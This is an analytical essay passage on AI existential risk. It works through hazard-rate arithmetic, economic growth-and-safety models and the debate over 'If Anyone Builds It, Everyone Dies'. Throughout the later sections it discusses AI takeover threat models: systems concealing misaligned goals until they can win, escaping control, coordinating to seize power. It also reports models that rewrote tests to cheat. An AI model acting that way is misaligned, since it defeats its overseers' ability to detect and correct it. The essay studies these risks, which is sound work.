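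| Constant hazard per year | Chance of 71 years without the disaster | Chance of the disaster in the next 85 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 8% |
| 1% | 49% | 57% |
| 3% | 12% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.08% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | Less than one in a billion | Over 99.9% |

The 71 years are overwhelming evidence against a constant hazard as high as Snow's forecast implied, and strong evidence against one of 10%. They hardly help us choose between 1% and 0.1%, though the difference matters enormously to a child born today. If you had thought those two rates equally likely in 1955, you should now think the lower one only about twice as likely as the higher.

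Hellman tries to learn more by studying near misses. His analogy is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. That month, a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who had studied those failures could have seen the danger before the crash.

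He estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He considers 10% too high because deterrence has lasted so long, and 0.1% too low because it would mean current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. He counts one major crisis, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in the 66 years he had to work with. At that rate, 1,000 years would contain about fifteen such crises, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

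That last step depends on how dangerous such a crisis is. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. With Kennedy's lower figure, the chance that at least one of fifteen crises ends in war is 99.8%. With Bundy's it is 14%, and 0.1% a year no longer looks too low. There are good reasons to think Bundy was too optimistic, since the Americans did not know that the Soviets had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba, or that the submarines they were forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes. Even so, in 2008 Hellman himself put the chance that a major crisis leads to nuclear use at between 1% and 50%. Scouras, in *Reflections*, compares historical case studies, expert judgment, Hellman's kind of analysis and complex systems theory, and finds that no single method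 is enough to determine how likely nuclear use is.

Hellman uses his estimate to settle a dispute between two former US defence secretaries. James Schlesinger expected the country to need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", while Robert McNamara said that keeping nuclear weapons indefinitely would destroy nations. Hellman sides with McNamara. If his range is right, his practical case is strong, since even a risk of a third of a percent a year gives today's newborn a 25% chance of seeing a nuclear war in their lifetime. The claim that war is eventually certain needs more support. Hellman assumes a constant hazard because nobody can foresee which years will be dangerous, though he thinks that one month in 1962 probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. That simplification is reasonable over a lifetime, but extending it over many centuries means assuming that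 nobody ever makes the weapons much safer or gets rid of them.

### Background and transition risk

The nuclear standoff is a *background risk*, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. A *transition risk* is one that people take once, in passing from one situation to another. Bostrom calls these state risk and step risk. Building the first superintelligence might be a transition risk. If it carried a 10% chance of disaster, it would be as dangerous as 105 years of background risk at 0.1% a year. If success also ended all background risk, the chance of surviving for ever would be 90%. Without the transition, and with the background risk constant, it would be zero. (Someone choosing a launch date would also have to consider how quickly waiting makes the transition safer.)

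Speed affects the two kinds of risk differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first consider a hazard that depends only on the level of technology. If people pass through a dangerous level twice as fast, they face half as much risk there. If they stay at that level forever, disaster becomes certain because the hazard never falls.

In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, the danger comes from inventing things, and each new technology is one pull of the trigger. Faster progress brings the pulls forward without changing how many there are, and stopping avoids all the remaining ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. Doubling the speed halves the time that a given amount of progress takes. If the power is 1, it also doubles the hazard during that time, so the total hazard stays the same.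 If the power is 2, it quadruples the hazard, so the total doubles. AI may well be closer to the second case if developers in a hurry test each system less carefully, so speed can matter even if we have to take the risk sometime.

### Whether control of AI has to work for ever

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. In a later remark, quoted in the online essay *Designing for perpetual control*, he compares the problem to perpetual motion. He says an AI system that keeps learning and rewriting its code needs a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that each new version is as safe as the last.

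If the comparison means that permanent safety is impossible, it needs more support. Perpetual motion machines cannot work because they would violate the laws of physics, and nobody has found a similar law against safe AI. Yampolskiy says that nobody has formally established that control is possible, but that doesn't show it is impossible.

The argument is more persuasive as a claim about accumulated risk. Suppose each new version has a 1% chance of escaping control with disastrous results. After 100 versions, the chance that none has done so is 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero. This makes Yampolskiy's standard too weak, because if each version is only as safe as the last, and the first is not perfectly safe, disaster is eventually certain. Each version has to be safer than the last, by enough to keep the sum of the risks finite.

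Control does not have to be perfect to have a good chance of lasting for ever, though. If the first upgrade has a 1% chance of disaster and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the chances add up to 2%, and control has about a 98% chance of lasting for ever. There is some hope that the risk will fall like this, because a trustworthy system could help check its successor, but the successor will be more capable and may be harder to check. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, but disaster is certain only if the risk from each upgrade does not fall fast enough.

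Another reply is that a single transition might end the exposure. A superintelligence with good goals would have a reason to give its successors the same goals, and would probably be better at this than we are. It might also stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. The main danger would then come once, when people build the first such system. Yampolskiy, however, describes a system that never stops rewriting itself, and such a system's goals could drift a little with every change. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether good goals would last through endless self-modification. If they would, most of the risk is transition risk; otherwise it is background risk, which someone has to keep reducing.

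A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* points out that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the same logic would apply to humanity's control of itself. This is a good objection to the idea that the argument applies only to AI. It is not very reassuring, though, because humanity might be doomed too, and the commenter agrees that humans could not control much more intelligent systems for long.

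### Whether richer societies become safe enough

Economists have tried to explain why a hazard might fall fast enough to keep disaster from becoming certain. Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, models a society that divides its workers and researchers between consumer goods and safety. Consumption raises the hazard and safety work lowers it. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they move effort into safety. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Some think pollution follows the same pattern as countries grow richer.

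*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that faster growth can make each year more dangerous and still improve the chance of long-run survival, because society spends fewer years in danger before it becomes rich enough to pay for safety. But Aschenbrenner also finds that eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if a larger economy greatly increases the risk and the returns to research diminish quickly.

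In their later model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend directly on technology. A planner decides what share *x* of potential consumption *A* people may enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is

*δ* = *δ̄A*^α*x*^β, with β greater than both α and 1

Better technology raises the hazard if *x* stays the same. But because β is greater than α, people can lower the hazard by keeping their old standard of living as technology improves and spending all the gains on safety. At first the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises. Beyond a certain level of wealth, the planner gives up a growing share and the hazard falls.

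Whether the hazard declines fast enough depends on a parameter γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the last, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, and people may survive for ever. If γ is exactly 1, every doubling adds the same amount and the hazard falls only as 1/*t*, so disaster is certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level and disaster is also certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from economic research. In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% today, as in the first example above, but begins to fall in about 25 years. This makes the chance of surviving for ever about 65% instead of zero. Leaping ten years ahead along the same path would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

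Those results assume that safety policy responds to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which policy improves on a fixed schedule. In a version where the hazard starts at 1% a year, suppose safety measures divide it by (1 + *t*)², while technology multiplies it by (1 + *t*)^0.5. The hazard added up over all time is 0.02, and the chance of surviving for ever is 98%. If technology speeds up so that the power is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the total is infinite and disaster is certain. This is the speed claim from the legislature example with much higher stakes, and it is the case to worry about if AI accelerates and the institutions that manage it do not.

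Other assumptions remove the decline altogether. In one version of the model in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. Steady growth then adds the same amount to the hazard every year, so the hazard summed over time has no limit. Growiec and Prettner recognise that people might respond by investing in safety, as in Aschenbrenner's model, unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents them.

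Coordination is a serious problem for the optimistic models because the real world has no single planner. Each country would prefer to let others pay for safety, since it gets the benefit anyway. In a 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction*, the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh argues that companies also have stronger incentives to build dangerous capabilities than defences against them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can increase total risk if policy fails badly enough. In the abstract of a 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Their conclusion concerns technology in general, so it does not imply that speeding up AI alone would make anyone safer.

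### Thorstad's objection

People who worry about extinction often say that the risk is high this century and that reducing it is enormously valuable because humanity could survive for millions of years. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows that these claims conflict unless the risk later drops to a very low level and stays there, which he doubts will happen.

In his simplest model, each century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r*, and the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only as much as four centuries. Halving the risk in this century alone adds the value of half a century, because the people saved will probably die in a later disaster.

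Reducing the risk is worth more if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then 0.1% a century for ever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. That falls to 1.6 centuries if the later risk is 1% a century, or to 0.4 if the later risk stays at 0.1% but the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries. Thorstad's objection is about the value of prevention, and he does not deny that the present risk is high. But it means that nobody can consistently argue both that a high risk will continue for ever, making disaster certain, and that preventing one disaster now would secure a vast future.

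To have even a one in a million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep a constant hazard below about 0.00014% a century. Thorstad thinks Aschenbrenner's 2020 model is among the best arguments for a large decline in the hazard, but objects that it makes consumption the source of danger, when people mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed this in their later model and believe the new version meets his criticism. Thorstad also warns that safety technology can be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. He leaves open whether AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the remaining risks.

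## Sorting the premises about misaligned superintelligence

If building superintelligence is a risk that humanity takes once, the chance that the first attempt fails matters a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would almost certainly fail and everyone would die. But their claim has a condition that the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), leaves out. The book's central sentence, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is about a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with something like today's understanding of AI.

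With that condition, the claim is eventual. If a company used the methods of 2025 to build a superintelligence in 2400, Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the same result. Without the condition, it is an order claim, because people might find better methods first. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complains in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares slide between the two versions. He has a lot of sympathy for the first. He argues that the second assumes no change before superintelligence arrives will affect the outcome, even if researchers have decades more practice and years of experience with powerful AI. He found almost no defence of this assumption in the book.

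### The five premises

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He quotes a summary by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, which contains five main premises:

1. Superintelligence is possible, and someone will build it eventually.
2. Developers do not understand the minds of the systems they train.
3. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
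4. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gain power.
5. Humanity gets only one try.

Harms thinks the first four premises hold whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. He is right about some of them, but others depend on rates of progress because of how the argument uses them.

The earlier discussion of inevitability covers the first premise. Wildeford's summary adds that chess and Go programs kept improving after they reached human level, which is a good reason to doubt that human ability is a natural limit.

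The second premise is that developers make modern AI by training it, not by writing out its behaviour as instructions. Training adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can read those numbers and say what the system wants. This is a fact about the present, so no future change of pace can make it false. But the argument only works if developers are equally ignorant when they build superintelligence. If capability slowed down while research into the workings of AI systems continued, they might understand more by then. Harms mentions this possibility himself, and replies that today's systems are still alien and opaque. That is true, but the premise is still an order claim when applied to the first superintelligence.

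The third premise starts from what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might devote itself to curing diseases or to counting grains of sand, and its intelligence would not make it switch from one to the other. If the thesis is true, it is true however fast AI progresses. However, it shows only that a superintelligence *could* have bad goals, and to show that it probably would, we need to know what goals training tends to produce.

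Here Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with evolution. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what our ancestors wanted and what helped them survive became a large one when technology gave us more options. Soares expects something similar when an AI system that behaves helpfully today acquires new options.

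The philosopher William MacAskill objects that evolution was not trying to make creatures that would keep maximising their offspring in new environments, whereas AI developers are trying to do the equivalent. They can test a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up. They can also shape it in finer detail than natural selection shapes organisms, partly inspect its workings, and train against a general desire for power.

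Defenders of the book reply that the analogy was meant only to show that the link between training and goals is complicated. Their case for extreme difficulty relies on complications that appear late, after a system has reflected on its goals or built its own successors. The correction is fair, but it makes the third premise depend on the fifth, because late complications are fatal only if developers cannot learn about them from earlier systems and cannot recover from them afterwards. The third premise is also an order claim, since training methods might improve enough before superintelligence arrives.

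The fourth premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever a system's long-term goals are, it can usually achieve more of them with more resources, and less if someone switches it off. Soares added, in Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that keeping people happy and healthy is almost never the most efficient way to solve a problem. Power is useful regardless of when the system is built, but only if the system's goals reach far enough into the future. A program whose only goal is to finish the current chess game has little use for a power station.

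Power can be useful without being worth the risk of grabbing it. MacAskill suggests that a misaligned system might be risk-averse, in which case it could prefer reliably receiving a modest share of resources from people over gambling on getting everything. MIRI replies that taking control may become the safer option for a very capable system, because leaving humans in charge is also risky for it, since they might, for example, build a rival. Which option is safer depends on how strong the system is compared with everyone else. So the usefulness of power is an eventual claim, but the prediction that a system will try to take over also depends on whether its abilities get ahead of the world's defences.

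### How older arguments used a sudden jump

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski described how arguments for worrying about AI had changed. He found that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined a focus on alignment, a sharp jump in capability and the conclusion that catastrophe was likely. Later writers, including Paul Christiano, dropped the assumption of a jump and argued that misalignment could be an existential risk without it. Others stopped relying on alignment and worried about other risks, such as misuse.

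Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the older arguments in a 2020 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thought they relied heavily on a scenario in which one system goes from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful almost at once. If progress is more gradual, people have a better chance of noticing problems while they are small. He also objected to treating capability and goals as things developers supply separately, since the same training shapes both.

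In the online discussion that followed, Garfinkel called fast takeoff a core premise of the classic arguments. Another participant agreed only in a loose sense, saying that the arguments depend on a takeoff of somewhere between a week and ten years, and that it hardly matters whether it takes a week or a year. The participant thought the situation would look very different if AI spent five years or more around human level. If that is right, the classic arguments contain a premise about speed, but a fairly weak one.

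Yudkowsky and Soares used to put more weight on a sudden takeoff. According to *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, they tried to adopt a broader view in their book but still sound as though they are thinking within their old one. This history helps explain why critics look for a hidden assumption of sudden takeoff in the book, but it can't show that the book makes one, because a writer can reach an old conclusion through a new argument.

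### Collier's charge and Harms's reply

Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, made the charge most forcefully in *More Was Possible* (2025). She also worries about superintelligence, but thinks the book's near-certainty depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself in a rapid feedback loop. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one shot at aligning superintelligence. She argues that having one shot makes failure almost inevitable only if current systems are so different from superintelligence that we can learn nothing useful from them. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects us to get more than one shot.

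She also finds it suspicious that Yudkowsky's conclusion has survived such large changes in the technology. In 2006 he expected programmers to craft AI by hand, and now he argues from the fact that developers grow it through training. As she remembers the old argument, an AI's values would change drastically while it was rapidly improving itself. Harms remembers the problem as being that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or how to specify a process that would find them. If he is right, the old argument needed no jump at this point, and making AI systems readable is not enough to make them safe, since people could read every line of a hand-written system and still give it the wrong goals.

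Harms agrees that Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion with some likelihood, and expects one himself, but he denies that the argument requires it. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say they need only the premise that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. They think the possibility of a fast takeoff matters because it would leave less time to respond.

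Harms also points to the story in the middle of the book. In it, a company called Galvanic leaves its new AI, Sable, thinking overnight for sixteen hours, and Sable eventually takes over the world. Sable cannot improve itself much, and it becomes vastly superintelligent only after it has taken control. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that their argument does not depend on rapid self-improvement.

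In the comments on Harms's essay, Collier withdrew her strongest wording, accepting that she had conflated several ideas and that the most extreme version was not accurate. But she still thinks the argument requires a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous system and those before it. In her reading, Sable wakes up overnight with a new desire and ability to escape.

Another commenter disputed her reading, pointing out that earlier systems in the story have already thought about avoiding retraining, and that the engineers themselves first give Sable a form of reasoning that people cannot easily read. The commenter added that real developers often combine several large advances in one generation of AI. Collier replied that Sable later develops another way of thinking that its overseers cannot follow, and that no earlier system in the story improves itself during training.

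By this point Collier and Harms were arguing about whether progress would include a large jump, rather than how fast it would be. A story can leave out rapid self-improvement and still include a large jump, and Sable's night of thinking looks like one. So Harms has a good answer to Collier's original charge but not to the revised one. But a jump in one illustrative story doesn't prove that the argument needs one. Whether it does depends on why there would be only one try.

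Collier and Harms were closer to agreement on whether extinction is certain. Collier said that she would agree with a book that argued for an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. Harms conceded that Yudkowsky and Soares had not shown that extinction is certain. He wrote that the outcome depends on how good alignment methods are when someone first builds superintelligence, which he does not think anyone can easily predict. So even a sympathetic reader at MIRI treats the step from "with current techniques" to the unqualified claim in the book's title as uncertain.

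### MacAskill's missing middle

MacAskill's main complaint is that the book skips the period between today's AI and superintelligence. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, an online post that collects several critics' statements of the same problem, quotes his review. He thinks AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years, but he sees no good argument for a highly discontinuous leap. He says people could use this period to put huge amounts of AI labour into alignment research and get a much better idea of what the first superintelligences will be like.

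He therefore wants to replace the question of whether humans can align a vastly superior intelligence with a series of questions. The first is whether humans can align or control a system slightly below human level. The second is whether the humans and that system can together align the next one, and so on. For this to work, the steps have to be small enough for each system to help with the next (a shape premise), and the help has to arrive before a dangerous system does (an order premise). The helpers also have to be trustworthy, or people have to be able to check their work.

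In its reply, MIRI rejects the last condition. It argues that an AI too weak to notice that its goals conflict with ours is probably also too weak to do the alignment research properly. This might be true, but it assumes that the work can't be divided. A system could run experiments or find errors in a proof without being able to solve the whole problem, and people can often check such work more easily than they can do it.

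MIRI also says that it considers present research insufficient, not irrelevant as critics claim. In its view, a slower takeoff would help only as much as giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. MacAskill replies that this makes MIRI's confidence harder to justify. A radical break could explain why current work would be useless, he argues, but anyone who predicts that it will fall short has to estimate how much further it will get, including with help from AI.

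In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky says he is not calling any of the difficulties impossible for human scientists with 100 years and unlimited retries. So the claim that alignment work will fall short is an order claim with a long lead time. It could still be true if researchers had ten years instead of one, but false if they had a century.

Whether humanity solves alignment also depends on how hard people work on it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that in 2022 Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard". That is a prediction about people's choices, and people could prove it wrong.

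### Three meanings of "one try"

People who say that humanity gets only one try may mean any of these:

- Nobody could undo the failure.
- Lessons from weaker systems would not carry over to the first dangerous one.
- There would be no time to apply those lessons.

MacAskill quotes Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky often confuses the first two. Christiano agrees that people have to succeed on the first "critical" attempt, but says they can learn from earlier experiments and failures.

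**Irreversible failure.** If an AI system takes over the world and kills everyone, nobody can try again. This is an eventual claim and very hard to dispute. Harms uses "one try" in this sense when he compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. We might have only one chance to deflect the asteroid, even after learning a lot from launching many spacecraft. The comparison answers Collier's suggestion that having one shot implies that all previous work is useless. It also shows that irreversibility alone doesn't make failure likely, since an experienced space agency might have an excellent chance of deflecting the asteroid.

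Carlsmith (2024) gives a more everyday example in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. If he drinks from a bottle of water that contains a deadly poison, he will not learn from his mistake. Yet he drinks bottled water calmly because he has good reason to think it is safe. People also succeed at some difficult things on the first try, such as landing on the Moon, after practising in similar enough but less dangerous conditions.

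Suppose a company's alignment methods have a 95% chance of working on the first system that could take over. Failure would be irreversible, but the chance of catastrophe would be 5%. That is still an appalling risk, and it would accumulate if several companies took it. To conclude from irreversibility that catastrophe is nearly certain, we also need a reason to put the chance of success close to zero.

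**Lessons that do not carry over.** Collier attributes this sense to the book and thinks it requires a radical jump. Yudkowsky disagrees. In the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, Yudkowsky distinguishes between a time when people can observe their failures and a time when failure kills the observer. Even if AI moves smoothly from one to the other, he says, methods people tested in the first still have to work in the second.

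Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, also from the book's supplement. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, and you first test him by making him mock dictator of a town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and could beat him up or deny him the job. You therefore learn little from the test about what he will do once he commands a real army.

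MIRI gives a similar example of a general who receives one new soldier a day. No single soldier makes much difference, but one day the general can stage a successful coup, and his earlier loyalty may only have reflected his weakness. If lessons fail to carry over for this reason, smaller steps do not solve the problem. Small steps therefore help much more when the danger comes from a new kind of mind than when a familiar kind gains a new opportunity.

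However, a difference between two situations doesn't show that lessons from one will fail in the other. As a commenter in the same discussion noted, a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects misaligned systems to reveal themselves long before they could kill everyone. To stay hidden, he says, a series of them would have to care only about taking over, identify with future systems, and wait, all while concealing this perfectly and still making mistakes at everything else. He thinks that if we fail, it will be because we had many chances and missed them all.

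Simple arithmetic illustrates this disagreement. Suppose each generation of misaligned systems has a 10% chance of giving itself away, independently of the others. If there are two generations before one that could take over, the chance that developers get no warning is 0.9², or 81%. If there are thirty, it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that none of them will give itself away, because each can see that it would lose, and that otherwise the odds are as before. With thirty generations, the chance of no warning is then about 52%, and adding more generations can't bring it below 50%.

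Small steps therefore help a lot if systems make independent mistakes, but less if they all behave well for the same reason. They could do this without hiding anything. Harms notes that a weak system might never think about taking over, because such thoughts would not help it achieve its goals. Developers who looked inside it would correctly find no plot, but they still would not know what a stronger version would do.

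The evidence from current systems is mixed. Some have cheated on programming tasks by rewriting the tests, and their developers noticed, which supports Barak's view that bad behaviour shows up early. But a commenter on Harms's essay observed that companies knew about this problem before release and could not solve it quickly enough. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak says the continuity between current and future models is good news for research, but also makes him doubt any method that shows no sign of working now.

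**No time to apply the lessons.** A company might discover that its systems conceal their goals but need two years to find a remedy, when the first system that could take over is six months away. This premise is a claim about speed if the remedy is a law, and about order if the remedy is more alignment research.

Few participants rely on this sense alone. Harms agrees that going slowly would help and supports policies to achieve it, but he adds that earlier work still has to be relevant later. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that more time is enough. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they say that warning signs don't help people who don't know what to do about them. Their example is OceanGate, whose submersible *Titan*, which took paying customers to see the wreck of the *Titanic*, imploded in 2023.

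Besides irreversibility, the bare title therefore requires either a strong version of the claim that lessons will not carry over or a confident prediction that people will not learn and apply enough of them in time. If failure would be irreversible and we have serious doubts about whether our methods will carry over, building superintelligence with those methods is a reckless gamble. This weaker conclusion does not require a sudden jump, and Shlegeris and Collier both accept something close to it.

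### Whether gradual release lets developers fix their mistakes

Some critics deny that there will be a critical attempt. One commenter on Harms's essay argues that AI systems will take over more and more of the world's work and decisions without any one system being decisive. The commenter compares this to genetic engineering that makes each generation somewhat smarter and stronger, without anyone ever creating "the superhuman" who seizes power. On this view, developers could release imperfect systems, see what goes wrong, and correct the next version.

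This has worked before. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in its Sydney persona, tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier notes that such openly hostile behaviour had become extremely rare by 2025. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a similar strategy for early human-level systems, with safeguards that let developers catch and correct a misaligned model, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

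But Sydney was an easy case, because its behaviour was obvious, it did limited damage, and Microsoft had time to fix it. If a misaligned system behaves well until it can take over, people would discover the error too late to release a corrected version. So gradual release helps with mistakes that become visible while people can still correct them. Barak and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the worst mistakes are of this kind.

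Even if no single system is ever powerful enough to take over, there may still be a critical attempt. Carlsmith considers groups of AI systems that could take over if they coordinated, or if many of them happened to seek power at around the same time. People may need a superintelligence to protect them from a superintelligent hacker. As they rely more on such defenders, more of the world's power passes through AI, and eventually the systems might be able to take over if they joined forces. Carlsmith still thinks we should try to keep any single system from being able to take over, since a plot that needs many participants can fail if some refuse or cannot communicate.

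The time between failures matters more when systems do not coordinate. If one system escapes its developer's control six months before another, people may have dealt with the first by the time the second escapes. If the escapes are only a few days apart, people may not have had enough time. The critic's gradual world could therefore be much safer than a world with a single decisive system, but only if people correct failures faster than new ones appear.

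Collier also sees no fixed level of intelligence at which a system could conquer the world, because that depends partly on what it is up against. Biologists told her that the engineered organisms in many takeover stories would require long series of real-world experiments. A system might exceed human experts in many fields for some time while still being unable to defeat humanity, and people could use that time well or badly. Harms is right that a misaligned system capable of taking over would leave no second chance, but how long we have before such a system exists and what we learn in the meantime depend on rates of progress.

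The table separates the parts of the argument that are of different kinds.

| Premise | Kind | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | Eventual | A physical limit close to human ability |
| Someone will build it | Eventual, if development continues | A worldwide ban that lasts |
| Developers will not understand the first superintelligence | Order | Reliable ways to read a system's goals, found in time |
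| A superintelligence could have almost any goal | Eventual | Proof that high intelligence brings good values with it |
| Training will not instil the intended goals | Order | Training methods that still work when a system gains new options |
| Power is useful for almost any goal | Eventual | Evidence that trained systems have only short-term or limited goals |
| A misaligned system will be able to take over | Order | Defences that stay ahead of AI capability |
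| Nobody could undo a takeover | Eventual | A way for people to regain control afterwards |
| Lessons from weaker systems will not carry over | Shape, if the cause is a new kind of mind; eventual, if it is a new opportunity | Small steps in the first case; in the second, good evidence of how systems behave when they really could win |
| There will be no time to apply the lessons | Speed for laws and institutions; order for research | A longer gap between the warnings and the danger, or faster remedies |
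| Everyone dies if someone uses current techniques | Eventual | Evidence that current techniques work on systems that could take over |
| Everyone dies whatever techniques people have by then | Order | Adequate alignment methods before superintelligence |

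## Finding the claims that need a fast or abrupt takeoff

Several common claims about AI fail if takeoff is slow and smooth, meaning that it lasts decades and each new system is only slightly more capable than the last. Some depend on a short takeoff, and others depend on a large jump in capability between systems.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| One project will gain a decisive lead | Speed, compared with how fast rivals catch up; a large enough jump would also do |
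| Warning signs will come too late to act on | Speed |
| There will be no warning signs | Usually a jump |
| Institutions will be unable to respond | Speed |
| Safety research by outsiders matters more than research by AI companies | Mostly a jump |

A decisive lead is one that lets a single company or country overpower everyone else. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same pace. If their software doubles in quality every year, the leader's is about 1.4 times as good as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as good, although the lead is still six months. A rival may still catch up by stealing. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, predicts that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to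 steal the method and perhaps the system itself. The lead would then last only as long as the theft took.

Someone who says that warnings will come too late may expect many warnings but too little time to act on them. The claim that there will be no warnings usually depends on an abrupt jump in capabilities, unless weaker systems all behave well for the same reason, as Harms thinks they might. The claim about institutions depends only on fast progress, as the legislature example showed.

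The claim about outsiders is about who will do safety work when it matters most. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* (2022), Shlegeris argued that if takeoff is gradual, AI will transform the economy before it can threaten everyone. Companies would then have weaker systems with some of the same faults as the dangerous ones, commercial reasons to fix them, and far more staff than the small group who worried early. If takeoff is sudden, that group may be nearly alone in having prepared. AI is now a huge industry, so companies already work on the faults that annoy their customers. They have less commercial reason to work on faults that customers never see, such as a system that behaves well only because it is not yet powerful enough to win a conflict with humans. Outsiders' research on those faults could matter a great deal even in a slow takeoff.

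### How AI could speed up its own progress

Takeoff would probably be much faster if AI did the work of improving AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops that could drive one: AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build more chips. The software loop could run fastest, since it needs no new factories. It is also the most likely to produce a decisive lead, because a company could run it on chips it already owns, without help from the rest of industry.

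The software loop has a simple mathematical model. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *E* be research effort. Then

*dS*/*dt* = *S*^(1−β) × *E*

Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate, *E*/*S*^β. If β is 0, constant effort produces the same percentage improvement every year. If β is 1, each doubling of *S* doubles the effort needed to keep the same growth rate, because people have already found the easy ideas.

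Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good can do twice as much research on the same chips, so *E* is proportional to *S*, and the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(1−β). Each improvement adds research effort but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Forecasters compare the two effects using *r* = 1/β, which is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total effort spent on it so far doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below.

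The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better.

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
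| 3.6 | 7.3 months | 4.4 months | 2.5 years |

When *r* is 2, the equation gives infinitely good software after 41 months. That can't happen, so the equation must stop being true at some point, and anyone who uses it to predict superintelligence has to argue that it stays true for long enough.

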